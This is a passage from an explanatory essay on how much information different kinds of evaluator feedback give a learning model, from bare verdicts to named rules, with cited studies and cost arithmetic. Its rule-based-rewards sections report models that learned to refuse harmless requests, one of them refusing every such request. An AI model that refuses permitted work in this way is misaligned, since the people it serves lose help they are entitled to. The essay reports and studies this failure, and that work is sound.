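None of these methods learns separate constraints from bare labels. To do so, a learner needs feedback that differs between constraints.

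A modest version would return the index of one violated constraint. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) provides a starting point. Its learner keeps every candidate constraint that fits the feedback so far and takes only actions that all of them permit. The feedback can be a noisy yes-or-no signal whose probability depends on the constraint's value, and the algorithm extends to several constraints. A natural counterpart for several constraints is an evaluator that names one violated constraint at random, choosing constraint i with probability proportional to e^(f_i), where f_i is how badly the agent violated it. The evaluator then names the worst violation most often, but not always.

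It matters that the evaluator doesn't always name the worst violation. Suppose every route over the wet floor also passes through people, with severities of 0.2 for the wet floor and 0.9 for the people. An evaluator that always named the worst violation would never mention the wet floor. One that followed the formula would name it about a third of the time, so the chance of it going unnamed in ten such routes would be only 2%. The learner still couldn't assume that the unnamed constraints were satisfied, and it would still have to infer the step at which the violation occurred.

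## What is gained when feedback names or explains the violation

An evaluator can tell a learner more than "bad" in several ways. The table lists them in rough order of how much they reveal about a better answer, with invented feedback on the reply about Martin Hale.

| Format | Example | What the learner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Bad" | Where the fault is, what it is, and whether there are others |
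| Location of the first error | "It goes wrong at '400 milligrams'" | What is wrong with that, and whether the rest is acceptable |
| Named rule | "You broke the rule against quoting doses" | Whether the reply broke other rules too |
| Correction | "Suggest asking a pharmacist instead of giving a dose" | Which rule lies behind the change, and whether more changes are needed |
| Demonstration | A complete, acceptable reply | Which differences from the original mattered |

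A demonstration can show the learner a better answer without teaching it anything about the rules. It amounts to a reply with the verdict "good", so under the OR model it eliminates only the candidate rules that the reply would break. A polite reply with no dose, name or swearword may break none of the candidates and so eliminate none. The learner can copy it without finding out whether anyone minded the swearing. *Named-rule feedback*, which states which rule a reply broke, answers that question directly, at least for the rule it names.

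### From 1,000 attempts to two

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, compare several of these formats mathematically. Their learner sees only the feedback, never its reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each a description of the task that determines the reward and feedback for any attempt. After each attempt, it discards the hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly. If some attempt would be best under every remaining hypothesis, it makes that one. Otherwise, it makes the one with the highest reward under any single remaining hypothesis.

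Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its *transfer eluder dimension*, the length of the longest list of attempts in which each attempt could still teach the learner something about the reward. An attempt meets this condition if some pair of hypotheses agrees with the feedback on all the earlier attempts but predicts clearly different rewards for this one. The dimension is smaller when each piece of feedback reveals more.

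The paper's main example is a solution with L steps and S options per step. Only one option per step is correct, and the reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. With three steps and ten options per step, this is a combination lock with three dials. The table gives the paper's bounds and two figures for the lock, found by counting combinations.

| Feedback on an attempt | Bound, up to a constant | Bound for the lock | Most attempts needed to open the lock | Average information from the first attempt, in bits |
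|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 30 | 28 | 0.52 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10.0 |

With only a pass-or-fail verdict, each failure rules out one of the 1,000 combinations. If the feedback identifies the first wrong dial, the learner can solve the dials in order, with at most nine failures on each. If the feedback also gives the correct setting, the learner fails at most once per dial.

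Xu and colleagues don't include named rules in this comparison, but another of their examples is similar. The learner has to find a hidden string of L zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit right or wrong. For ten digits, the dimension is 1, while a single verdict on the whole string leaves 1,024 possibilities to try. Naming every fault works so well here because each digit has only two possible values, so a learner who knows a digit is wrong also knows the correct one. On the lock, a learner given a list of all the wrong dials could still need up to ten attempts, trying the same digit on every dial at once and then moving on to the next digit.

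For most prohibitions, naming the broken rule also tells the learner how to fix the reply. A learner told "no doses" knows to remove the doses. Suppose again that three of 60 candidate rules are in force, and that somebody can write a reply that breaks all 60. A grader that listed every broken rule would identify all three from that one reply. A grader that named one broken rule at a time would need three replies, each avoiding violations of the rules already named. If the grader said only whether a reply broke any rule, the learner would need at least 16 replies.

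That gap is large, but far smaller than the gap between 1,000 and 28. The lock is an extreme case because nearly every attempt fails, so a failure gives the learner almost no information. In group testing, the learner can choose replies that are about as likely to pass as to fail, so each verdict gives close to one bit. Naming the fault therefore saves the most attempts when acceptable outputs are rare and the learner can't test the parts separately.

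The drop in dimension also overstates the benefit in one respect. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total reward the learner loses while learning, and this limit grows with the square root of the dimension. Reducing the dimension from 1,000 to 30 therefore lowers the limit by a factor of about six, if nothing else in the formula changes. A problem with a high dimension can also be easy to learn. If the feedback states the best action and the rewards of the other actions could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet the learner needs only one attempt to find out what to do.

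The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is in the starting set, that the learner can tell which hypotheses fit the feedback, and that on average no false hypothesis fits better than the true one. If the learner misreads the feedback in a consistent direction, the guarantee gets worse at every step, so more feedback doesn't help. Xu and colleagues tried a version of their algorithm with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Battleship and Minesweeper, where it outperformed a simpler prompt. But all the players in a game got the same kind of feedback, so these experiments don't compare feedback formats.

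### When a score for the whole is nearly as good

Under other assumptions, feedback on every step has little advantage over a single score at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded episodes and only the total reward for each. It also has a list of candidate reward functions, each assigning a reward to every possible step, and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any method designed for step-level feedback.

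They prove that, for any policy, the error in its estimated total reward is at most a constant times

L^(3/2) × √(C × log(R/δ) / n),

where L is the number of steps, R the number of candidate reward functions, n the number of episodes and δ the accepted chance of failure. C describes how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. If C is 5, the policy takes no action in any state more than five times as often as the recorded episodes did. Methods that see every step's reward depend on C in the same way, so the lack of step-level feedback costs at most a factor that grows as a power of L. That factor isn't necessarily small, since for 20 steps L³ is 8,000, but it is a ceiling and doesn't grow exponentially.

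Totals are enough, which is surprising because errors can cancel. If a learner overestimates one step by 0.3 and underestimates another by 0.3, the total is still correct. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same state. When robots reach a doorway by several routes and leave by several others, an error about one route in can't cancel against every route out.

However, the theorem guarantees good estimates for whole policies, not correct attribution of cost to their parts. Suppose the left and right ways into the doorway have costs of 0.5 and 0.2, and the left and right ways out have costs of 0.4 and 0.1. The four complete routes then have total costs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The totals would be the same if the costs were 0.4 and 0.1 on the way in and 0.5 and 0.2 on the way out. The learner can therefore find the lowest-cost route without knowing how much of the cost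 arises before the doorway.

This result doesn't contradict the one from Xu and colleagues, because Jia and colleagues assume moderate coverage, which the combination lock lacks. On the lock, a single correct dial earns no credit. Its reward can be written as a sum over steps only if the state records the earlier digits, and the whole reward then belongs to the last step. Random attempts make that rewarded step once in 1,000 episodes, while a policy that always enters the right combination makes it every time. C is therefore 1,000, the same exponential number that Xu and colleagues get for bare verdicts.

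Language models often lack this coverage too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that if each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, covering the last step means covering the whole text. Their result applies more readily to robots, which can reach the same position by different paths.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to learners that gather their own data. When a single fixed distribution of states and actions could cover all the policies under consideration, learning from final scores again takes only a modest factor more episodes than learning from step rewards. But they also construct tasks with d unknown parameters that are hard to learn from final scores even though they last only two steps. A learner with step rewards needs on the order of d² episodes, while one with only final scores needs a number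 exponential in d.

All these comparisons count episodes, which favours step-level feedback because each episode then contains many labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that takes 12 legal reasoning steps, so an evaluator must supply 12 labels per case instead of one.

A learner with a simulator or an automatic grader can also locate errors from final outcomes alone. It restarts the task many times from just before a step and from just after it, and scores the step by the change in success rate. If 60% of runs succeed from before the step but only 20% from after it, the step scores −0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that the best policy for these scores is also best for the original reward. Scoring the step by the success rate after it, here 20%, can lead to a worse policy.

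Training on outcomes may teach a model to track the steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model's written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct if the model predicts outcomes accurately and the outcome depends closely on those steps. The result does not hold if the model can predict the outcome more easily from something else in the input. An assistant's chatty manner would be such a shortcut if it nearly always accompanied doses, names and swearing.

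### Testing a named rule before adopting it

These results concern rewards and steps, but a learner may need the list of rules itself. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li and colleagues present an algorithm called TRACE that builds up a list of a user's requirements one at a time:

1. The algorithm picks a candidate requirement and adds it to those it has already adopted.
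2. If no output could satisfy the longer list, it sets the candidate aside.
3. Otherwise, it shows the user up to m outputs that satisfy the list, and reads the response to each.
4. If a response contradicts the list, it rejects the candidate. If none does, it adopts the candidate.
5. It repeats this until it runs out of candidates or reaches its limit, then returns an output that satisfies everything it has adopted.

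One version of the algorithm picks candidate requirements at random and learns only whether each response contradicts the list. The other also records any requirement that a response names and tests it first. Naming a requirement therefore affects only the order of testing, and the algorithm can still reject that requirement.

Even the yes-or-no version gets more information than a bare verdict would give. Suppose it is testing "from the 1980s" and the user replies, "I wanted a comedy". The user is dissatisfied, but the reply doesn't contradict the 1980s, so the signal is "no contradiction". A bare "bad" wouldn't show whether the decade was wrong or something else was missing. The experiments may therefore understate how much named rules improve on bare verdicts.

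In one run, a user wanted sports programmes from the 1980s, and the algorithm had 36 candidate requirements. It first tested "film". In the first response, the user objected that the suggestions weren't all TV shows, weren't all about sport and weren't from the 1980s, which ruled out "film" and named all three requirements. The algorithm then tested each one on 15 lists of recommendations and adopted all three. Of the 46 responses it collected, the last 45 only confirmed what the user had said in the first.

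Li and colleagues prove a limit on the number of candidates that each version has to test. With H candidates, K real requirements and an accepted failure rate of δ, the limits are

- H × ln(2K/δ) with yes-or-no signals, and
- (64/p) × (K + ln(4/δ)) with named rules,

where p is the chance that an informative response names a real requirement the algorithm doesn't have yet. Only the limit for yes-or-no signals depends on the number of candidates. With three requirements and a failure rate of 5%, it is 288 tests for 60 candidates and about 47,900 for 10,000. With named rules, it is 473 in both cases if p is 1, and twice that if p is one half. On paper, then, names only start to help at about 100 candidates, but these are worst-case limits, and in practice names helped much sooner.

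### Where the guarantee stops

Both limits assume that the algorithm never detects a contradiction where there is none, and that users contradict a wrong list often enough for the tests to catch it. Each candidate must also either leave a best answer available or make every available answer noticeably worse. The limit for named rules also requires that every name be correct and that every false candidate be incompatible with the real requirements, as "from the 1990s" is with "from the 1980s".

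Prohibitions rarely meet the last condition. An assistant that avoids doses and private names can also avoid house numbers, because the three prohibitions don't conflict. If TRACE tested "don't give house numbers", users would have no reason to contradict it, so TRACE would adopt it. It would probably reject "don't discuss ibuprofen", but only because a user who had asked about ibuprofen would complain.

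This behaviour suits the algorithm's purpose of returning an output that meets all the real requirements, because extra requirements do no harm as long as they don't rule out every good output. When the goal is to identify the rules, the extra requirements are errors, and an operator who inherited the list couldn't tell which prohibitions anyone had wanted.

### What the names added

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the number of candidates in a form of Mastermind with a three-position hidden code and 3 to 20 colours. Each candidate requirement assigned one colour to one position. The feedback marked every position as exact, present elsewhere in the code or absent. Each version could test up to 80 candidates, and each table row covers 100 runs per version.

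| Candidates | Success, yes-or-no signals | Average tests | Success, named rules | Average tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 9.1 | 100% | 3.9 |
| 18 | 100% | 18.8 | 100% | 4.8 |
| 30 | 98% | 29.4 | 100% | 6.8 |
| 45 | 88% | 45.4 | 100% | 10.5 |
| 60 | 74% | 50.8 | 99% | 18.1 |

Naming the broken rule kept success near 100% with far fewer tests. The number of tests still rose with the number of candidates, although H doesn't appear in the limit for named rules. Presumably p fell because, with more colours to choose from, a guess is less likely to put the right colour anywhere.

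The advantage was similar in less artificial tasks:

| Task | Success, yes-or-no signals | Success, named rules |
|---|---|---|
| Film and TV recommendations | 51% | 90% |
| Twenty Questions | 84% | 100% |
| Guessing everyday things | 87% | 99% |
| Writing a haiku | 54% | 100% |
| Writing a tanka, a five-line poem | 14% | 100% |

In several of these tasks, the feedback both named the broken rule and supplied a correction. For the poems, it included the number of syllables a line should have. Feedback limited to "this line has the wrong number of syllables" would have left the algorithm to search for the right number. The gains therefore come from naming and correcting together, and the experiments don't separate the two.

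Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the feedback in different forms and tried three prompting methods for improving its answers. In Twenty Questions, all three methods succeeded every time when a program first converted the original wording into a list of named requirements. With yes-or-no signals, they succeeded between 19% and 43% of the time. When the model read the original wording itself, two of the methods succeeded only 11% and 12% of the time, but the third, in which the model criticised and revised its own answers, succeeded 73% of the time. The value of an explanation can therefore depend heavily on how the learner processes it.

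On film recommendations, the same model succeeded at most 42% of the time with named requirements, whichever of the three methods it used. TRACE's 90% isn't directly comparable, because TRACE showed users about 60 lists per run and the prompted model showed at most 20. With a limit of 20 lists for both, TRACE reached 73% and the best prompting method 42%. With a limit of 60, they reached 86% and 48%. Most of TRACE's lists serve to confirm requirements, and it could show fewer to a less patient user. When it tested each candidate on one list instead of five, under the limit of 20, the average number of responses fell from 18.6 to 4.4, while success fell only from 73% to 65%.

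TRACE sometimes succeeded without finding all the rules. With named requirements, it showed the user an acceptable list at some point in 95% of the film runs, but it adopted all the real requirements in only 59%. A system can also have the right rules and still be unable to follow them. In a travel-planning test with 50 requests, TRACE adopted all the stated requirements in 84% of cases when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and 86% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, but only 16% of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's.

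### When the names are wrong

People misname rules, and programs misread what people write. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues replaced some of the named requirements in the film task with false ones of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE with programs that adopted every named requirement immediately:

| Share of names replaced | TRACE | Best program with immediate adoption |
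|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Programs that adopted each named requirement immediately did badly even before the researchers added any errors. They collected all the real requirements in 94% of runs, but they also collected false ones and had no way to remove them. In Twenty Questions, where the names had almost no errors, immediate adoption succeeded every time. Testing names first is therefore worth the extra responses mainly when the names are unreliable.

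Missing names did much less damage than wrong ones. When Li and colleagues deleted half of the responses, the share of runs in which TRACE showed at least one acceptable list fell only from 95% to 93%. When they made half of the names false, it fell to 67%. An evaluator who isn't sure which rule a reply broke may do better to name no rule than to guess.

TRACE could recover from false names because a separate rule-based program checked for contradictions, and the researchers left that program's input uncorrupted. A deployed system might have to use a language model for this check. When Li and colleagues replaced the program with Qwen3-4B in the yes-or-no version, success on film recommendations fell from 51% to 12%, or to 8% when the model reasoned before it answered.

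## When richer feedback is worth its price

Feedback that names the broken rule takes more work to collect than a bare verdict. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them current, and raters have to check replies against them and will sometimes name the wrong rule. Whether this feedback is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the number of judgements needed.

### The break-even condition

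Let c_v be the price of a bare verdict and c_n the price of a judgement that names a rule. If a learner needs N_v bare verdicts or N_n named judgements to reach the same goal, names are cheaper when c_n × N_n is less than c_v × N_v, or

c_n / c_v < N_v / N_n.

Richer feedback is worth buying when it cuts the number of judgements needed by a larger factor than it raises the price of each one. In the example with three rules in force among 60 candidates, repeated halving takes up to 18 bare verdicts, while a grader that names one broken rule at a time needs three judgements. A trainer could then pay up to six times as much for each named judgement. With two rules in force among six candidates, the learner needs four bare verdicts on average or two named judgements, so the trainer could pay at most twice as much.

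A rule list also has a fixed cost F, for writing the rules and training the raters. Over the whole project, richer feedback is worth its price only if F + c_n × N_n < c_v × N_v, and a small project may never meet that condition.

The ratio also depends on the goal. A learner that only has to predict disapproval on familiar traffic may gain little from names. But if the trainer needs to distinguish two rule lists that forbid exactly the same replies, no number of bare verdicts is enough, so N_v is infinite. The trainer then only has to decide whether the distinction is worth collecting names for.

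In the Mastermind experiments, Li and colleagues measured how many candidates were tested by TRACE, the algorithm that tests candidate requirements one at a time. With nine candidates, it tested 9.08 on average with yes-or-no signals and 3.91 with named rules, a ratio of 2.3. With 30 candidates, it tested 29.35 and 6.77, a ratio of 4.3. The last column below divides each count by the success rate before taking the ratio, because the yes-or-no version failed in 26% of runs with 60 candidates and its raw count understates the testing needed per success.

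| Candidates | Ratio of tests | Ratio of tests per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 45 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The ratios count candidates tested, and one test can take up to 15 rounds of feedback, so a ratio of four does not mean that names are worth four times as much as a verdict. TRACE drops a candidate at the first contradiction but needs all 15 rounds to adopt one. It has to adopt three to find the code, which takes 45 rounds with or without names. If one round were enough to reject each wrong candidate, a run with nine candidates would take about 51 rounds without names and 46 with them, a ratio of 1.1. With 30 candidates, the ratio would be 1.5.

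Other features of the game distort the ratio in both directions. The yes-or-no signal carried more information than a bare "bad", so a learner given only "bad" would need more judgements. But the game's names took no effort to produce and were always correct. A developer who wants the ratio for a real system has to measure it by training one copy on each kind of feedback and comparing how much feedback each needs to reach the same score.

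### What it costs people to check rules

Checking five rules takes a rater less than five times as long as giving a single verdict, because the rater reads the conversation only once. Suppose reading takes 60 seconds and each verdict or rule check takes 10. A single verdict then takes 70 seconds and checking five rules takes 110, about 1.6 times as long.

Rating time rises faster once the list of rules is too long for one person to check. Glaese and colleagues had raters check a baseline model's conversations against the rules written for Sparrow, and limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue. Under that limit, checking all 23 rules would take five raters, and each would have to read the conversation. With the same invented timings, they would spend a total of 530 seconds, 7.6 times as long as a bare verdict takes.

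Their usual procedure took less work. A rater received one rule, tried to make the model break it, and then reported whether it had. This takes little more work than giving a bare verdict and always identifies the rule being judged, but it leaves the other 22 rules unchecked.

Asking about specific rules also made the verdicts more consistent. Glaese and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.37 when raters judged whether a conversation broke a general rule against harm. On the same conversations, it rose to 0.53 when raters judged specific rules and the researchers merged their answers into a single "broke at least one" verdict. That is still modest, and it measures only agreement about whether there was a violation, so two raters who blamed different rules would count as agreeing.

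The researchers then trained two classifiers on these annotations to predict whether a conversation broke any rule. One received each rule along with the conversation and made a separate prediction for each rule, while the other was trained only on the merged label. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random violation above a random acceptable conversation.

| Classifier | Half the training data | All the training data |
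|---|---|---|
| Judges each rule separately | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Sees only the merged label | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The classifier with the rules did better with half the conversations than the one without them did with all of them, so the one without them needed at least twice as many judgements. By the break-even condition, it would have been worth paying up to twice as much per conversation, and possibly more, for the names of the broken rules. But two raters had checked every conversation against every rule, at no more than five rules each, which may well have cost more than twice as much.

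The classifiers in this comparison also differed in design. The one with rules answered a written question, while the other had a simple output layer added to the model, so part of the gap may come from that difference rather than from naming the rules. But the gap may also be understated, because the merged labels were probably more reliable than ordinary bare verdicts, since the raters who gave them had considered specific rules.

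A rule list also directs raters' attention. Raters told to provoke financial advice did so more often than raters probing for harm in general, even though the general instructions listed financial advice as an example. But at least 19 of the 566 general-harm conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. With a form that offers only the listed rules, raters would have to leave these harms out or choose the wrong rule.

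Rule-by-rule collection can also leave gaps. To protect raters' well-being, the researchers collected less data on some unpleasant or sensitive rules. Training did not reduce violations of several of these rules, including those against insults and medical advice.

### Having a model check the rules

A language model can check a long list without getting tired. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used one at OpenAI to grade replies during reinforcement learning. They divided a policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". The grader estimates the probability that each one is true, and the total reward is

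R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N.

R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is its weight. A φ can cover one proposition or a category, such as "ideal reply", that combines several. The number of weighted terms ranged from 18 to 23, depending on whether the model should comply, decline gently or decline outright.

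To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked them correctly. This took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to refine the grader's instructions.

They compared the result with a model trained on people's safety ratings and with one that had no safety data. These are the percentages from a blind evaluation by members of the research team:

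| Training data | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and people's safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and gives them equal weight. By that measure, the model trained on people's ratings did worse than the model with no safety data. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a false refusal would rank the models differently. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained on people's ratings gave safe replies 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 69.3% for the model with no safety data.

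The experiment behind these figures compares people who apply a policy as a whole with a model that applies it piece by piece. The people followed detailed guidelines and rated replies from 1 to 7. The figures also don't compare feedback that names the broken rule with feedback that only signals disapproval.

The largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly, but the smallest judged only 44% correctly, which is worse than chance. Models trained with smaller graders also refused more harmless requests, so using a cheaper grader can bring back the problem the rules were meant to solve.

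### Spelling out a rule for each prompt

Even a good grader has to work out what a general rule forbids in a particular conversation. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this in advance by writing a checklist, or *rubric*, for each of 3,489 prompts. A rubric lists an average of 4.5 specific harms that a reply might contain, with exemptions for acceptable content, and eight questions about usefulness.

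One prompt asks for a warm, humorous explanation of cream-gas canisters, including how it feels to inhale the gas and how to make them. Four models gave replies that would all get the bare verdict "unsafe", but a developer would need to fix different things in each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasant sensations without enough warning. GLM-5.2 and Llama-3.1-8B also gave production steps, and MiniMax-M3 added where to get the canisters.

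The researchers checked three AI judges against people's verdicts on 236 replies. The table shows how often they agreed, in per cent:

| Judge | General safety instructions | Text of the relevant policy | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2 | 84.7 | 90.3 |

Giving the judges the relevant policy made almost no difference. They improved only when the rubric spelled out how that policy applied to the prompt. So a rule's name or text may be of little use to a grader that can't apply the rule to the case at hand.

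Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may have given it an advantage, but the other two judges improved too, by five and nine points. The comparison with people covered only the final verdict of safe or unsafe, so it doesn't show how often the judges picked the right items. The rubrics are about 4,000 characters each, which is a lot for a human rater to read before every judgement, but not for a model. Li and colleagues used them to evaluate models and did not test them as a training signal.

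### How often the names are right

A *guard model* screens requests and replies for a deployed system. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one called BabelGuard-7B to give a verdict, name any broken rule and explain its decision. The rules come from laws, draft laws and official guidance on AI in 13 language settings. The tests included simple requests, requests disguised as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and replies written to be borderline.

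| Test material | F1 for the verdict | F1 for the named rule | Violations detected | Violations named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 0.97 | 0.96 | 99% | 95% |
| Disguised requests | 0.90 | 0.87 | 97% | 92% |
| Borderline replies | 0.66 | 0.61 | 49% | 44% |

When the model detected a violation, it usually named the right rule, apparently about nine times in ten even for borderline replies. Its main weakness with borderline replies was missing half of the violations. With disguised requests, it had the opposite problem and reported a broken rule for 19% of the harmless ones.

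Naming the broken rule was probably easier here than it would be in deployment, because Zhao and colleagues supplied the relevant rule with each input when they tested the verdicts. The model might name rules less accurately if it had to choose from the full list. Three other language models graded whether each name was correct, so the figures also depend on how accurate that grading was.

A trainer may spend the least effort by having a model suggest which rule was broken and asking a person to confirm it. This saves time only if the rater checks each suggestion, since a rater who accepts them all adds work without removing errors.

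### Turning many scores back into one

Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so a trainer who collects a separate score for each rule must then combine them. The strictest way is to give a reward of 1 if the reply satisfies every rule and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to a single verdict of approval or disapproval.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, compared this reward with more detailed ones. They trained two small models to follow instructions such as "write ten titles of eight words each". A judge model with access to code counted the relevant parts of each reply, which also made it possible to measure how badly a reply missed a constraint. The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction following:

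| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| Share of constraints met | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Average of partial scores | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| Share met, with partial credit for failures | 52.8 | 55.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward achieved about 55% of the largest gain in both models. The more detailed rewards helped because the training method compares eight replies to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. Before training, the smaller model met every constraint on only 5% of the researchers' own test prompts. At that rate, all eight replies would fail about two thirds of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them under an all-or-nothing reward.

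The best reward limits partial credit so that it can never outweigh a constraint that the reply actually meets. If a reply meets m of n constraints, and g is the average partial score (from 0 to 1) on those it fails, the reward is

R = (m + g) / n.

Suppose one reply meets one of two constraints and completely fails the other, while a second reply narrowly misses both, scoring 0.8 on each. A plain average gives the replies 0.5 and 0.8, so it favours the one that met neither constraint. The formula gives them 0.5 and 0.4, so it favours the one that met a constraint.

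In these experiments, the prompt stated the constraints, so the models only had to learn to meet them. If the rules were unstated, separate scores might help more, because the model would also have to discover what the rules were. Counting how many rules a reply meets also ignores how serious each violation is. Under the three rules in the ibuprofen example, a reply whose only fault is swearing and a reply whose only fault is revealing Martin Hale's slipped disc would both meet two out of three.

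Weights can fix that, but somebody has to choose them. Mu and colleagues tried setting theirs by hand, with 1 for an ideal reply, −1 for disallowed content and equally spaced values in between. The resulting models generally refused more harmless requests than the model with fitted weights, though some were also safer.

### Scoring only the rules that matter

Another way to save money is to score fewer rules. If two replies both swear, a rule against swearing doesn't help decide which is better. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*. They chose the five rules from a pool of 100 on which two replies differed most, with some preference for rules relevant to the prompt. A language model scored both replies on those five rules, and the reply with the higher average was preferred.

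They used 1,000 pairs labelled in this way to train a reward model, then tested it on 740 safety comparisons:

| How the training pairs got their labels | Correct |
|---|---|
| Five rules with the largest differences | 95.1% |
| All 100 rules | 93.9% |
| GPT-4's overall preference, without rules | 93.4% |
| Five random rules for each pair | 93.3% |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8% |

The best method got about nine more comparisons right than scoring all 100 rules, and about 13 more than a plain preference. Random rules did no better than no rules, so any benefit came from choosing the right ones. The reward model improved most at preferring refusals of questions a model shouldn't answer, where its score rose from 82% with all the rules to 91%. On harmless prompts with alarming words, its score fell from 96% to 93%, so a developer worried about false refusals might prefer one of the cheaper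 methods.

Choosing which rules to score also takes up-front work. To find the rules on which two replies differ most, a grader would have to score both replies on all 100 rules, which defeats the purpose of choosing. Li and colleagues did this once for a large set of examples and trained a small model to predict the five most useful rules for a new pair. Each new pair then needed ten scores instead of 200.

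### Keeping the list current

When a rule changes, how much relabeling is needed depends on what raters recorded. Suppose an operator drops the rule against swearing. If raters only marked replies "bad", they have to recheck every bad reply that contains a swearword. If they also named one broken rule for each bad reply, they can skip those labeled with another rule, such as "privacy", and recheck only those labeled "swearing", which might have broken another rule too. If they had checked every reply against every rule, a program could update the labels without any rechecking.

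Graders that read written rules are even easier to update. Mu and colleagues found that when they improved the instructions for a proposition, the better judgements applied to all the data at once. Human ratings take longer to correct, because fixing them may mean discarding or recollecting data. Zhao and colleagues designed their benchmark so that a revised law requires new examples only for the affected rules.

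An early failure in Mu and colleagues' project shows that hidden mistakes in ratings can waste a lot of work. Their first model trained on people's safety ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had rated good refusals of harmful requests highly, but only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal with a low rating. The data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned that refusing was good. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, and the researchers discovered the problem only after a full round of reinforcement learning. They fixed it by adding low-rated refusals to the harmless prompts as contrast cases.

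A written list of rules needs maintenance, though. Raters must learn each new rule, graders need retesting, and if nobody updates a rule, raters and graders will confidently cite the outdated version.

### Three ways to spend a labelling budget

A trainer can collect only verdicts, ask raters to name the broken rule with every "bad", or ask only when a verdict is ambiguous. Suppose raters judge 1,000 replies and mark 100 of them "bad". Of those, 70 would break only one candidate rule and 30 would break several. A verdict takes one unit of effort, and naming the rule takes three more.

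| Policy | Total cost | Saving in judgements needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdicts throughout | 1,000 | – |
| Names for every "bad" | 1,300 | 23% |
| Names only for ambiguous "bad" verdicts | 1,090 | 8% |

If the candidate list is complete, naming the broken rule for the other 70 bad replies adds nothing, because only one rule can explain each verdict. Names are much more valuable in ambiguous cases. In the example with six candidate rules and two in force, a "bad" on a reply that would break a, b and c gave only 0.3 bits of information. If the rater then names one of the broken rules, choosing at random when there are two, the name adds 1.3 bits. Another bare verdict could add at most one bit. The trainer should therefore ask for the name if it costs less extra than about 1.3 verdicts. Otherwise, the trainer should probably get a verdict on a contrast case instead, if somebody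 can write one.

Bare verdicts are enough for a filter that only has to block bad replies and whose rules rarely change. They also make sense when contrast cases are easy to collect, such as when an automatic grader can judge thousands of outputs. And they may be all a trainer can get from ordinary users, few of whom will read a list of rules before pressing a thumbs-down button.

Naming the broken rules in every disapproval is easier to justify when the rules change often, have many exceptions or differ greatly in severity. It also suits systems that have to explain their refusals, and developers who want to use the reasons as training text, as in the experiments that trained models on rationales alone. If a capable model does the checking, naming the rules may take so little extra work that there is little point in deciding which cases to skip. There is also little point if most bad replies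 break several rules, because nearly every verdict that doesn't name them is then ambiguous.

The mixed policy fits the cases in between, where human raters are expensive and most violations are obvious. None of the studies above tested it against the other two, so only the arithmetic supports it. It also depends on the learner knowing when it is unsure, because a learner that wrongly believes it has identified the rule won't ask. This is a weakness, given how overconfident language models were about the rules they guessed in the card games.

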